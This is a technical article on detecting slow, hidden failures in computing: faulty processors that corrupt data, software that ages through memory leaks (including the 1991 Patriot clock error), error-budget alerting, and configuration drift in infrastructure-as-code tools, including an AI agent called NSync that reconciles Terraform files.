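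For the other 30% of defects, the interval between tests doesn't matter. Ripple runs about 15 billion tests in six months, more than 200 times as many as Fleetscanner had run in its lifetime, but doesn't find the 23% that need Fleetscanner's longer and more disruptive tests. Fleetscanner cannot find the 7% that show up only when a processor switches rapidly between live work and test instructions, because its tests run continuously on an idle machine. Both percentages are shares of the defects that at least one of the tools found, so they don't measure how many escaped both.

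Testing only new chips would not be enough either. Meta's engineers ran the same computation on one processor once a day, and it gave the right answer for six months before it began to fail. The processor was probably still working properly during those months, since Dixit and colleagues attribute the failure to gradual degradation of the chip. But a log of some 180 right answers shows no trend, unlike the bearing's temperature. A record of how close the processor was to failing, such as the lowest voltage at which it still computed correctly, might have shown one.

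### Why the same test keeps passing

A faulty processor is usually wrong only some of the time. Dixit and colleagues illustrate this with a chip that multiplies 3 by 5 correctly but gets 10 for 3 times 4. A test would find this fault only if it tried 3 times 4, and no test can try all of the about 3 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of 64-bit numbers. The result can also depend on the chip's voltage, clock frequency and temperature.

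*Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of over one million processors by researchers at Tsinghua University, Ohio State University and Alibaba Cloud. The testing programme checks every processor several times before use and then every three months, with 633 test programs from the manufacturer. It found 3.6 faulty processors in every 10,000, some of which had passed several rounds of the regular tests before failing one.

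Temperature explained several of the puzzling cases. One processor produced errors in one test only above 59 °C, which is within its normal working range but well above its idle temperature of about 45 °C. Several days of testing below 59 °C produced no errors. Another processor failed a test only if a more strenuous one had run just before it and heated the chip. On a third, errors became rarer after engineers updated the testing software. The tests had not changed, but the new version was more efficient and so produced less heat.

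An operator could respond by heating every processor for long periods, but this wears out the chips, almost all of which are healthy. A system called Farron instead slows down live work when a chip gets unusually hot, which keeps the chip away from the temperatures at which such faults appear. Farron also uses a record of earlier results to decide which tests get the most time. On a large group of machines, 560 of the 633 tests had never found anything. By concentrating on the rest, Farron cut a round of testing from 10.5 hours to one hour while detecting a larger share of the known errors.

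That result comes from six processors already known to be faulty, so it shows that Farron is good at finding familiar faults again. Tests that have never found anything might be useless, or might be the only ones able to find a rare fault that hasn't yet occurred. Farron runs them only in the time left over.

*ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Stanford and Google, provides the most direct measurement of repeated misses. The researchers tested 20 servers for more than 2,000 hours each. Google had confirmed that all 20 were defective, and each had failed at least one earlier test. Six never failed a test during the study. If each hour of testing had even a 1% chance of producing an error, independent of the other hours, a server would have had about a two-in-a-billion chance of passing 2,000 hours. The tests almost certainly never created the conditions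 in which those six servers fail.

The study introduces ITHICA, which makes a program carry out individual instructions twice with the same inputs and compares the two results. An ordinary test program instead compares its final answer with one known to be right. ITHICA's comparison would miss a fault that produced the same wrong result both times, but the researchers found that this is rare, because an instruction's result on a defective chip depends on what the rest of the chip is doing at the time. In 24% of the errors, both results were wrong and they differed from each other.

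Of the 14 servers that failed a test, five failed only ITHICA's checks. One of these five showed errors only when the program ran eight instructions in a row before repeating them. Across this group and more than 3,000 other servers that Google had withdrawn on suspicion of being defective, ITHICA's checks found 39% more defective machines than checks of the programs' final answers. Both kinds of check ran in the same programs for the same length of time, so the gain came from the checking method.

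The two studies differ on what makes a test effective. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that failing tests used the defective instruction far more often than passing ones did. Vavelidou and colleagues looked at 22 faulty servers that only one program could catch, and for 13 of them, another program used the failing instruction more. They put more weight on the sequence of instructions leading up to the failure, since only one of their 14 servers still went wrong when they ran its failing instructions in isolation.

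Data from Google suggest that a single pass is weak evidence that a processor is sound. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) ran a large set of tests on processors known to corrupt data. The median chip gave 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of testing, or one in about 1,200 hours. If the errors come at a steady rate, an hour of such testing has less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the chip. In the Alibaba study, by contrast, about half of the pairings of a faulty processor with a test it fails produced more than one error a minute. A test that suits the fault can therefore find it in minutes, while a general mixture of tests may take weeks.

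As a set of tests finds the faults it can detect, it turns up fewer new ones and the remaining machines look healthy, which an operator can easily mistake for success. Mitra and colleagues report that this happened many times at Google, and that further testing then found many more defective chips.

### Evidence from ordinary operation

Google also collects evidence that doesn't come from tests. Mitra and colleagues list the ways the company found the defective machines among a widely used type of server.

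| How Google found the machine | Share | Machines per million |
|---|---|---|
| A few days of testing after installation, before any live work | 12% | 479 |
| Later testing, in idle moments or with the machine out of service | 29% | 1,099 |
| System health signals | 49% | 1,886 |
| Checks that engineers had built into critical software | 10% | 393 |

Each row counts only the machines that the rows above it had missed. Health signals might have found more than 49% on their own, since machines that testing removes early can't go on to show other symptoms. Health signals found 83% of the machines that had got through both kinds of testing. The table leaves out defective machines that escaped all four methods.

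Health signals include crashes, freezes, errors that the hardware reports, and failures of checks that programmers write into their code for conditions that should never occur. Some of these need no memory. A single report of an arithmetic error that the processor could not correct is good grounds for suspicion. Other signals mean little until several have accumulated. Mitra and colleagues don't divide the 49% between these two kinds of signal, so we can't credit all of it to keeping a history.

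They do describe one rule that depends entirely on history. It concerns crashes of the kernel, the central part of the operating system. Kernels crash for many reasons, including bugs and software that degrades as it runs, and a single crash on a large server is unremarkable. A modern processor consists of many cores that work side by side, and a manufacturing defect usually affects only one of them. The rule looks back over 30 days of crashes on one machine. A core might come under suspicion if

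- the machine has had at least five kernel crashes,
- at least 80% of them happened on that core, and
- the crashes happened in at least three different functions of the kernel.

The last condition is there because a software bug tends to crash the kernel in the same function each time, whereas a faulty core can cause a crash almost anywhere. The second is unlikely to be met by chance. If a processor had 32 cores and crashes were equally likely on each, the chance that at least four out of five would fall on the same core would be about 1 in 6,700. No single crash provides this evidence, so a check that looks only at whether the machine crashed last night would miss it.

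Google then tested the suspected processors intensively. The tests confirmed data corruption in over 70% of cases and found no sign of it in under 10%. The rest needed a person to investigate further. The true rate of false alarms may be lower than the tests suggest, because some defective machines pass thousands of hours of tests, as the six in the Stanford and Google study did. The 70% covers only the cores that the rule flagged. Mitra and colleagues don't report what share of all faulty cores the rule finds, and it will miss a core that corrupts data without ever crashing the kernel.

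The rule needs a month of crash records that include the core and the function. A job that reads them once a day would be enough, so no process has to run continuously.

Google's 12% is far below the 90% of faulty processors that Alibaba's tests found before live use. The gap is partly due to what each company counted. Alibaba's figure includes tests on delivery from the factory, while the first row of Google's table covers only the few days after installation. More importantly, the Alibaba study counted only faults that its tests had found and the manufacturer had confirmed. When Google sent selected defective chips back to their makers, the makers could not reproduce any fault in 36% of them. A company that looks for faults only with tests, and counts only confirmed ones, will probably conclude that its tests catch nearly everything, because it never counts the faults they miss.

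Meta reported in July 2025 that Fleetscanner now covers all its machines every 45 to 60 days, and that Ripple does so within days. A newer system, Hardware Sentinel, analyses the errors that ordinary programs trigger in the kernel and looks for cases that point to a particular core, without running any tests. Meta says that Hardware Sentinel outperforms the testing-based methods by 41%, but doesn't define the measure. Like Google's rule, the system depends on the faulty processor causing some visible error.

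This is a problem in training large AI models, where thousands of chips work in step and exchange results after every round of calculation. Some corrupted values make the whole calculation fail, which is easy to notice. Others are wrong but plausible, and the chips pass them on as if they were correct. According to Meta, training then appears to progress without really improving the model, and this can take weeks or months to notice.

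One of Meta's countermeasures repeats randomly chosen training steps on a separate group of machines and compares the results. If they differ, the training stops, and engineers investigate only the machines involved. This works without a crash or advance knowledge of how the chip fails, because the second group of machines provides the right answer. It requires extra machines, a lot of extra data traffic and changes to the training software.

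## Software that wears out while it runs

A processor that gives wrong answers needs replacing, but a program that misbehaves after weeks of running often needs only a restart, because the problem is what it has accumulated and not its code. *Adaptive Detection of Software Aging under Workload Shift* (2025) defines software ageing as slowdown or failure after a long period of continuous running, as internal errors build up and exhaust a machine's resources. In a memory leak, a program fails to return memory it has finished using, so the machine gradually runs short. Programs can leak handles, the tokens they use to refer to open files or connections, in the same way, and the supply of handles is limited. Rounding errors can also grow with running time, and in 1991 one of them disabled a missile defence battery.

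### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot air-defence battery that should have engaged it never fired. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to the battery's control computer, which had been running for more than 100 hours.

A Patriot radar tracks a missile by predicting where it will be next and looking only at that part of the sky, the "range gate". The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time of the last radar detection. The system's clock counted the time since start-up in whole tenths of a second, and the computer converted this count into a number with a fractional part, using only 24 bits. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, so the converted time was slightly too small.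 GAO's figures imply an error of about 0.000000095 seconds for every tenth of a second counted. After 100 hours the count was 3.6 million, and the calculated time was wrong by about a third of a second.

| Hours since start-up | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances assume a missile flying at about 2,000 metres a second. At the 3,750 miles an hour that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, they would be about a sixth shorter. At either speed, the shift grows in proportion to running time. Army officials told GAO that a Patriot cannot track a Scud once the range gate has shifted by 50%, which happens after about 20 hours.

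A test in the first hour would have found a shift of 2–3% and passed. The Army had designed the Patriot to move around and operate for only a few hours in one place, so a short test matched its intended use. Restarting the system takes 60 to 90 seconds and resets the clock to zero, so any test that began with a restart would have passed, however long the battery had been running.

On 11 February the Army received Israeli data that did reveal the problem, showing a shift of 20% after eight hours. The shift is proportional to time, so it would reach 50% after 20 hours, but Army officials didn't calculate this. They assumed other users were not running their batteries for eight hours or more at a time. They wrote a software correction, released it on 16 February, and on 21 February warned users that "very long run times" could cause a shift, without saying how long that was. The correction reached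 Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. If the warning had included the 20-hour figure, crews would have known when to restart.

The Israeli data came from recorders that Israeli commanders had attached to their batteries. The Patriot had no built-in recorder, and US commanders had decided against external ones because they feared the recorders might cause an unexpected shutdown.

Once engineers understood the fault, a memoryless check could guard against it. The time since the last restart determines the size of the error, so a check that read this time and raised an alarm at 15 hours would have been enough.

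### Predicting when the memory runs out

Most leaks are less regular than a clock, so engineers have to estimate their speed from readings. Suppose a server normally uses 50% of its memory, and a new program leaks 0.9% of the total each day. A monthly check raises an alarm at 80%. If the leak starts just after one check, the next check, on day 30, reads 77% and raises no alarm. The memory runs out on day 56, four days before the following check. Memory use takes about 22 days to rise from 80% to 100%, so a leak that starts at a random time has about a one-in-four chance of filling the memory before any monthly check raises an alarm.

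The check on day 30 could have predicted the crash weeks ahead by comparing its reading with the previous month's, which requires storing only one number. Memory use had risen by 27 percentage points in 30 days and 23 points remained, so at that rate the server would run out in about 26 days. If ordinary readings vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, this forecast would typically be off by about three days.

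Daily readings can allow an earlier forecast. A straight line fitted to the first 14 days of the leak gives its speed with a standard error of 0.13 points a day, which is enough to predict that memory will run out in about six weeks, give or take a week. With seven readings, the standard error is 0.38 points a day, more than 40% of the leak's actual speed.

A forecast is also more useful than a fixed limit because people need time to fix the problem, and a limit of 80% guarantees only a certain amount of free space. If usage grows by 0.05 percentage points a day, the last 20 points last 400 days, but at 5 points an hour they last four hours. Robust Perception's *Reduce noise from disk space alerts* makes this criticism of disk space alarms, which often go off weeks or months early and sometimes too late to help. It recommends fitting a line to the last hour of readings and raising an alarm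 if the disk would be full within four hours.

The rule uses a function in Prometheus, a widely used monitoring program. Onikute (2026), in *Exploring the predict_linear function*, explains that fitting the line to a longer history makes the forecast less sensitive to brief fluctuations but slower to respond when the trend changes. Grafana's *Alerting on forecasts* gives a slower version of the rule, which reads 14 days of history, looks seven days ahead and runs every 12 hours. The check is a short job, and the memory is in the database it reads.

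Straight lines suit disks that fill steadily, but Onikute warns against using them for quantities that fluctuate. Sudden drops are a particular problem. If somebody frees ten points of memory on the leaking server halfway through a 14-day window, the fitted line slopes slightly downwards, even though memory use rose by 0.9 points a day both before and after the clean-up. In *Online Memory Leak Detection in the Cloud-based Infrastructures*, Jindal, Staab and colleagues (2021) tested a more elaborate line-fitting method that uses only a machine's total memory use. It correctly classified 85% of 60 hand-labelled virtual machines and misclassified the other nine.

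Microsoft reduces the noise by pooling data from many machines. *RESIN* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that has looked for memory leaks in the company's Azure cloud since late 2018. These leaks can take days to months to develop, and testing usually catches the faster ones. For each program, RESIN counts how many machines have a copy using at least 50 MB of memory, at least 100 MB, and so on up to 50 GB. Changes in workload on different machines roughly cancel out, but a leaky release of a program raises the counts across the whole cloud. RESIN looks at the last 15 days and treats a count as abnormal if it rises in the final five days to more than 3σ above its average for the first ten.

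On past data from Azure, this method gave fewer false alarms and missed fewer leaks than any of four fixed limits, such as one that raised an alarm when a program used more than 500 MB on more than 40 machines. RESIN reported 564 suspected leaks in 14 months. Developers resolved 291 of the reports and judged seven of those to be false alarms, though the other 273 may have included more. The researchers found four leaks that RESIN had missed or caught late, but they could count only leaks that somebody else had noticed.

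### Spending an error budget slowly

Some slow losses consist of failures that users notice, each too minor to matter on its own. *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of Google's *Site Reliability Workbook*, explains how to set alarms for them. An SLO, or service level objective, is a target such as "99.9% of requests succeed over 30 days". The 0.1% of requests that may fail is the error budget. The burn rate is how fast the service uses up this budget, and a burn rate of 1 would use it up in exactly 30 days. At this target, an error rate of 1% is a burn rate of 10, so the budget lasts three days.

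The obvious alarm, which goes off whenever at least 0.1% of requests have failed in the last ten minutes, could sound 144 times a day, every day, on a service that still met its target. Google instead alerts an engineer when a problem uses a set share of the error budget within a given window. The error budget is the number of failures the target allows over 30 days. If the limit is 2% of the budget in one hour, the alarm triggers at a burn rate of 0.02 × 720, or 14.4, since 30 days contain 720 hours.

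| Window | Burn rate that triggers an alarm | Equivalent error rate | Budget spent by then | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 14.4 | 1.44% | 2% | Page the engineer on duty |
| 6 hours | 6 | 0.6% | 5% | Page the engineer on duty |
| 24 hours | 3 | 0.3% | 10% | Ticket for the next working day |
| 3 days | 1 | 0.1% | 10% | Ticket for the next working day |

Each alarm also requires the burn rate to be above the limit over a window one twelfth as long. Otherwise the three-day alarm could stay on long after the problem had ended.

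A steady error rate of 1% never triggers the one-hour alarm, even though it empties the budget in three days. The six-hour alarm catches it after 3.6 hours. An error rate of 0.2% empties the budget in 15 days without triggering any of the first three alarms, and the three-day alarm catches it after 36 hours. An error rate of 0.09% triggers no alarm, which is correct because the service will meet its target. Computing the one-hour figure more often would not catch these losses. Lowering its limit would, but brief, harmless bursts of errors would then also wake the engineer.

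Google advises against a simpler form of memory, in which an alarm goes off only after the error rate has stayed too high for a set period without a break. The timer resets at the first good reading, so if every request fails for five minutes out of every ten, an alarm that waits for ten bad minutes in a row never goes off, although each burst uses up almost 12% of the month's error budget.

Burn rates are less useful for services with little traffic. If a service gets ten requests an hour, one failure in an hour means an error rate of 10% and a burn rate of 100 (Google's text gives 1,000, apparently by mistake), which would page an engineer at once.

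Burn-rate alarms also come too late for most leaks. A leaking server may answer every request correctly until its memory is nearly gone, so its error budget can still be intact when its forecast memory use is already alarming.

### Restarting on purpose

In *Software rejuvenation* (1995), Huang, Kintala and colleagues proposed a remedy that doesn't depend on anyone noticing a trend. Operators stop a program at a quiet time and immediately restart it in a clean state. A long calculation can resume from a saved checkpoint, so it keeps its progress. The researchers reported on the method's use at AT&T, including in a system that collected telephone billing data.

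Restarting the leaking server every four weeks would keep its memory use at about 75% or below. If each restart takes four minutes, the 13 restarts in a year add up to less than an hour of downtime. Without them, the server would crash six or seven times a year. Like replacing emergency equipment at a fixed age, scheduled restarts make up for poor inspection because they don't require finding the defect.

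However, restarts help only if the program ages. *A workload-based analysis of software aging, and rejuvenation* proves, for a mathematical model of a program, that the failure rate settles at a constant if nothing leaks and rises as leaks accumulate. At a constant failure rate, a program that has run for a year is no more likely to fail in the next hour than one that has run for a week, so restarting it only adds downtime. The best interval between restarts depends on how quickly the risk rises. Hiroshima University's *When should long-running software be restarted?* describes a way to estimate this interval directly from observed data. Choosing a good schedule therefore requires memory of the program's past behavior, although carrying it out does not.

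Recent measurements suggest that some ageing is normal. In *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications*, Santos, Vitagliano and colleagues (2026) had AI models write four small web services in each of three programming languages. All 12 programs passed their functional tests. When each ran under a steady load for 48 hours, memory use rose significantly in 11 of them, by 1.3 to 4.4 MB an hour. At the fastest rate, a program would take about five months to use the test machine's 16 GB of memory, so neither a short test nor an alarm set at 80% memory use would have caught the growth during the experiment.

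Three comparable open-source programs written by people gained memory 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast as the AI-written versions in the same language, though they were not exact equivalents. The figures cover memory use on the whole machine over only two days, so some of the growth may not be a leak and might have levelled off later.

A long-running process is therefore a risky place to keep a system's history. It holds that history in working memory, so a restart that clears leaked memory also erases any history not saved elsewhere.

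### Monitors that age, and restarts that hide the evidence

Monitoring software can age too. Two of the four services that Santos and colleagues studied were monitoring tools, one for the processes on a machine and one for whether other services were online. Both used more memory over time in all three languages.

In October 2012 a memory leak in a monitoring program disrupted part of Amazon's cloud. According to AWS (2012), the company's cloud division, each storage server ran a small program that sent maintenance data to a collection server. After staff replaced a failed collection server, some storage servers still had the old address, and their reporting programs slowly used up memory as they kept trying to reach it. The following Monday, many storage servers could no longer handle customers' requests, and recovery took about six hours. AWS was monitoring each server's total memory use,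 but no alarm went off. These servers normally use all their available memory, so a leak is hard to detect from the total. AWS decided to monitor each program's memory use separately and to limit how much a low-priority program could take.

Lou and colleagues found a similar fault at Azure, in a program that watched for changes to a configuration file. It originally waited indefinitely for a change, which blocked restarts, so developers made it wake up every five seconds. Each time it woke, about 17,000 times a day, it caused the kernel to set aside another small block of memory and never released it. The program's own memory use was not high, because the leaked memory belonged to the kernel.

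When RESIN finds a leak, it chooses the least disruptive restart that will clear it. Restarting a single program typically takes under two seconds, and rebooting a whole machine takes about four minutes. In a typical month RESIN reboots more than 4,600 machines. Between September 2020 and September 2021, unexpected reboots of customers' virtual machines due to low memory fell by a factor of 41. But a restart destroys the contents of memory, which developers need to find the faulty code, so RESIN postpones restarts while it is collecting them.

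Restarts can also hide a leak from anyone who only looks at memory use. If the example server restarts every week, its readings stay between 50% and about 56%, and a line through several months of readings would be flat. If the leak then doubled in speed, the highest readings would rise only to about 63%, still far below the alarm. A record of the growth between restarts would show the change. If operators restart the program only when it slows down, a count of restarts would also show the change, much as the increasingly frequent filter changes did at Davis-Besse. Both records have to be kept outside the program that restarts.

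In one case at Azure, restarts helped cause a steady growth in memory use. A program added rules to a machine's firewall when it started and was supposed to delete them when it exited. Another bug made it crash repeatedly before it could delete them, and each new start added the same rules again. The firewall's memory use kept growing, even though the program itself never ran for long.

A restart also does not clear what a program has written to disk. Two of the AI-written availability checkers kept a database of every service anyone had registered, with no limit and no way of deleting old entries. A job that starts fresh each time can still slow down if it reads a file that keeps growing. A CUSUM avoids this because it stores only one number, but a job that keeps full readings needs a rule for discarding old ones, and that rule also limits how slow a trend the job can detect.

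## Configuration drift and the moving reference

A restart clears a program's memory but reloads the machine's current settings, including any that somebody changed by hand months ago. To find such changes, an operator needs a description of what the settings should be. Many organisations keep one in files, a practice called infrastructure as code. The files declare settings such as how many servers there should be, what software they start with and which networks may reach them. A tool such as Terraform or AWS's CloudFormation compares the declared settings with the live ones in the cloud, lists the differences, and on request changes the cloud to match the files. Configuration drift is any difference that arises outside this routine.

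*Manage resource drift*, a tutorial from HashiCorp, the company that makes Terraform, has the reader create drift on purpose. The Terraform file gives a server one access rule, which lets administrators connect through port 22 (ports are the numbered entrances to a machine). The reader bypasses Terraform to replace this rule with one that opens port 8080 to the whole internet. Terraform's next comparison lists one rule as missing and one as new, and an ordinary run of Terraform would reverse the swap.

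### Where drift comes from

Engineers often have good reasons to bypass the configuration files. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes three common situations, drawn from interviews with a major cloud provider. During an outage, engineers change live settings directly because that is the fastest way to restore service. When they tune performance, they try many values in quick succession, and clicking a button is easier than editing a file for each trial. When they debug, they turn on extra logging or temporary dashboards. Drift arises when nobody copies the changes back into the files.

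Some drift happens without an engineer changing anything. Automatic scaling adds servers when demand rises and removes them when it falls. Errors by cloud providers can also cause drift. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an intermittent fault that creates a server without its access rules while Terraform reports success.

The best measurement of how often people bypass the files comes from Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* (2025), for which the monitoring company searched customers' AWS activity logs from March 2025. About 80% of organisations used at least one infrastructure-as-code tool, but at least 38% still made changes in production by hand through AWS's website. The true share is probably higher, since Datadog counted an organisation only if manual changes showed up in all of its monitored accounts. The figure covers actions such as starting a server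 or opening a port, so it doesn't measure how much drift remained afterwards.

Surveys suggest that drift is common and costly, though the companies behind them sell products to address it. *Demo* (Bhagvanthakur, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by the company Firefly in which two-thirds of organisations reported seeing drift every week. In Firefly's *The State of IaC 2026* (2026), a third of respondents linked drift to a costly production incident and 8% to significant downtime, while nearly 20% had no process for detecting or fixing it.

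Security staff surveyed for Reach Security's *Configure → Drift → Breach → Repeat* (2026) reviewed the settings of their security tools 6.5 times a month on average and took 8.3 days to fix a problem after finding it. If the reviews are evenly spaced, a bad setting goes unnoticed for a little over two days on average, then takes more than eight days to fix. Doubling the number of reviews would shorten this total of ten or eleven days by only about one day. Reach also reports that 74% of respondents had a confirmed incident or breach in the past year because of a badly configured security tool. Some of those tools may have been badly configured since installation, so the figure doesn't measure breaches caused by drift.

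### Why a fixed file needs no memory

Suppose the file requires a company to keep its activity logs for 365 days, and somebody shortens the live setting by one day each week. A nightly job that compares the setting with the file finds the difference on the first night, when the setting is 364. If nobody runs the job for a year, its first run finds 313 instead of 365. Either way, one run detects the change without results from earlier nights, however slowly the setting moved.

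Unlike the bearing's temperature, a setting has no random variation (σ = 0), so the threshold can be zero and any difference can raise an alarm. Most settings therefore don't need CUSUM, which adds up small deviations to detect a shift hidden in noise. The declared file is a kind of stored record, but it contains the intended settings and no history of the checks.

Not every difference matters, however. AWS's *Detect unmanaged configuration changes to stacks and resources with drift detection* warns that CloudFormation may report drift when the file has 1024 MB and the live setting is 1 GB. Automatic scaling causes far more noise. Bhagvanthakur made 62 changes to a test system on AWS, of which 34 imitated automatic scaling and only eight affected security. A plain comparison raised 62 alerts. The tool tfdrift ranks each difference by the kind of setting it affects, and reporting only the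 two most severe ranks cut the alerts to 17. These included seven of the eight security changes, or 87.5%, although the paper gives 94%. The tool missed a change to the software version that a small cloud program runs on, because its rules ranked that change as medium.

A list of differences to ignore reduced the alerts further, to 12. But the check no longer compares an ignored setting with anything, so any value passes. If the file instead allows between 2 and 20 servers, a jump to 500 raises an alarm, but a slow rise from 5 to 19 doesn't. As with the bearing, the threshold is some way from the normal value.

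### What the file leaves out

CloudFormation compares only the values that the template sets explicitly, so it doesn't check settings left at their defaults. It can't compare passwords, because AWS never returns them, and it can't match a Lambda function's code to its source. A group of resources with nothing CloudFormation can check still gets the status IN_SYNC, the same as a group that passed every comparison.

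Terraform's drift detection has a similar limit. It misses changes to what HashiCorp's *Continuous validation* calls "unmanaged attributes", which are values that the configuration files don't set. HashiCorp's *Use health assessments to detect infrastructure drift* therefore advises users to set every critical value explicitly. That doesn't help when a whole resource is missing from the files. As Yang and colleagues point out, Terraform can detect a change to a server it manages, but not a new network that somebody created outside Terraform.

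Reddit's outage on 14 March 2023 involved a setting that was not recorded in any file. The site was down for 314 minutes after an upgrade of Kubernetes, the software that runs its programs across many machines, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Interesting Learnings from Outages*. Geek Cookbook's *How a Kubernetes 1.24 upgrade broke Reddit for > 5h* (2023) quotes Reddit's account of the cause. Part of the network relied on certain machines to pass routes to the others, and a setting identified those machines by the label "master". The new version of Kubernetes removed that label, so the setting no longer matched any machines.

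The setting was "committed nowhere", and Reddit's engineers identified it only during the later investigation, when one of them happened to remember that the site used the feature. The setting had stayed the same while the software around it changed, so it hadn't drifted in the usual sense. Even if a file had recorded the setting, a nightly comparison would have found nothing, but engineers preparing the upgrade could have searched the file for the word "master".

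Defaults can also change without anyone editing them. Slides from a conference for reliability engineers (USENIX, 2024) describe a Kubernetes cluster whose machines began booting from a new system image. The image set a much lower limit on how many network connections a machine could track, and nobody detected the change. An upgrade then replaced the old machines with new ones, and problems built up over about a week.

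Other settings become unsafe by staying the same. Access keys are long passwords that let programs log in to the cloud, and the longer a key exists, the more chances it has to leak. Among AWS users with such keys, the share with one more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026, according to Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026). A key that matched the file when it was created still matches it three years later, so a comparison finds no drift. A memoryless check can still catch old keys by reading their creation dates, just as reading the time since the last restart would have been enough for the Patriot battery.

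### Five approved changes to one rule

Suppose the file does cover the setting and everyone follows the routine. A company's file contains an access rule for its customer records. Over two years, managers approve five changes to the rule. Each time, an engineer edits the file and then runs Terraform, so the live rule matches the declared one and the nightly comparison never finds drift.

| Version | Which accounts | From where | Login | Access | Reason for the change |
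|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Billing team | Office network | Password and one-time code | Read | Original rule |
| 1 | Billing team | Anywhere | Password and one-time code | Read | Staff work from home, and still need the code |
| 2 | Billing team, auditors | Anywhere | Password and one-time code | Read | Annual audit |
| 3 | Billing team, auditors | Anywhere | Password; code for people only | Read | A reporting program can't enter a code |
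| 4 | Billing team, auditors | Anywhere | Password; code for people only | Read and edit | The program has to correct addresses |
| 5 | Whole company | Anywhere | Password; code for people only | Read and edit | Staff keep changing teams |

A reviewer who compares each version with the one before always finds a single difference with a sensible reason, but comparing version 5 with version 0 shows that all four conditions have loosened. Under the original rule, a thief with a stolen password also needed a one-time code and a connection to the office network. From version 3 onwards, the password of a billing program's account is enough, from anywhere in the world. By version 5, the password of any program in the company works, and the thief can alter the records as well as read them.

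No single approval removed the protection. Whoever approved version 1 relied on the code, and whoever approved version 3 may have relied on the office network, which had stopped being a condition two versions earlier and so didn't appear among the changed lines.

The same applies to a number that changes in steps from x₀ to xₙ. Comparing it with the original value shows the total change, xₙ − x₀, while comparing it with the previous value shows only the last step, xₙ − xₙ₋₁. A job that compared the bearing's temperature with the previous night's would see a rise of only about 0.1 °C, hidden by ordinary variation, every night until the bearing failed. An intruder can exploit this by slowly shifting a statistical baseline that updates itself, and code can degrade in a similar way under repeated AI edits.

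When somebody edits an access rule on AWS's website, a tool called IAM Access Analyzer can highlight any access that the existing version didn't grant, as AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* explains. The existing version is one possible "reference policy", according to AWS's *Checks for validating policies*, so a company could keep version 0 as the reference instead. Every later version would then fail the check, because version 1 already grants more than version 0 did. Reviewers who had accepted version 1 might well start ignoring the failures, unless they read the growing list of differences behind each one.

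Access Analyzer can also test a rule against access that nobody should ever have. In an example on the AWS Security Blog, the check rejects a rule that would let its holder stop or delete the activity logs. The blog also describes a workflow that runs both kinds of check whenever a developer proposes a change. For the customer records, a company could forbid any rule that lets someone outside the office open the records with only a password. Version 3 breaks this condition, and a memoryless check could detect that without knowing about versions 0 to 2. However, someone has to think of the condition in advance, and people have to keep it in place when it blocks a reporting program that the billing team wants.

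### Accepting the live state

People can also move the reference by editing the file to match a change that has already happened. Terraform keeps two references, its declared files and a "state file" that records the settings it last found. In HashiCorp's tutorial, the reader first updates only the state file. Comparing the state file with the cloud would then show no difference, but an ordinary Terraform run would still try to reverse the change because the declared file hasn't changed. The reader next adds the port 8080 rule to the declared file, alongside the original rule. After that, every comparison finds no difference, even though port 8080 is still open to the internet.

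When a live setting no longer matches the deployed file, editing the file to match is often the right decision. If engineers changed the setting to end an outage, restoring the old value could bring the outage back. CloudFormation's older previews compared a new file only with the previous file, so a routine update could overwrite such a fix without warning. AWS's *Using drift-aware change sets* describes a newer kind that compares the live settings, the last deployed file and the new file. If the new file matches the live setting, CloudFormation resets the drift status and leaves the resource alone. Later checks can't distinguish a good emergency fix from a bad one that somebody accepted.

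In Reach's survey, 18% of respondents named unclear or outdated baselines among their main obstacles to controlling drift. A company that never updates its baseline will get constant false alarms, which people learn to ignore, but updating it after every difference leaves nothing to measure drift against.

### NSync and the question of intent

Copying live changes into the files by hand is slow, and Yang and colleagues built an AI system called NSync to do it. Every change to the cloud, whether it comes from Terraform, a website or a typed command, reaches the provider as a request, which the provider logs. NSync reads the log, so it can find new resources that Terraform's own comparison misses.

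A language model labels each logged change as the creation, deletion, update, attachment or detachment of a particular resource. NSync then reduces the list to its net effect, so attaching a disk, detaching it and attaching it again becomes one attachment. An AI agent edits the declared files to match. Running the edits to test them would alter the live system, so the agent uses a read-only tool that lists the remaining differences and a second tool that makes it review all its edits so far. After a success, the agent can save what it learned in a text file for later runs on that project.

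The researchers tested NSync on 372 cases of drift in five public Terraform projects containing 47 to 1,930 resources each. They took most of the changes from AWS's published operating procedures, such as turning on monitoring for a server, and prepared a correct file for each case. They compared NSync with a general-purpose agent that used the same language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025.

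| | Correct on a single attempt | At least one of three attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose agent | 49% | 71% |
| NSync without saved notes | 76% | 95% |
| NSync with saved notes | 80% | 97% |

The paper's headline accuracy of 0.97 is for three attempts. The researchers could check those attempts against the correct answer, but an engineer would have to work out which of the three proposed edits was right. The notes help a little on average, though on one of the five projects they lowered single-attempt accuracy from 70% to 65%.

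NSync doesn't separate intended changes from unwanted ones. In the paper, "intent identification" means working out what changed, not whether anybody authorised it. The tool that lists the remaining differences treats every change as one that belongs in the file. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some changes should be reversed, but leave the distinction to future work. Their test cases contain only wanted changes. The general-purpose agent sometimes failed because it concluded that running the existing files would fix the drift, which would have undone the change. Undoing it would have been correct if an intruder had made the change.

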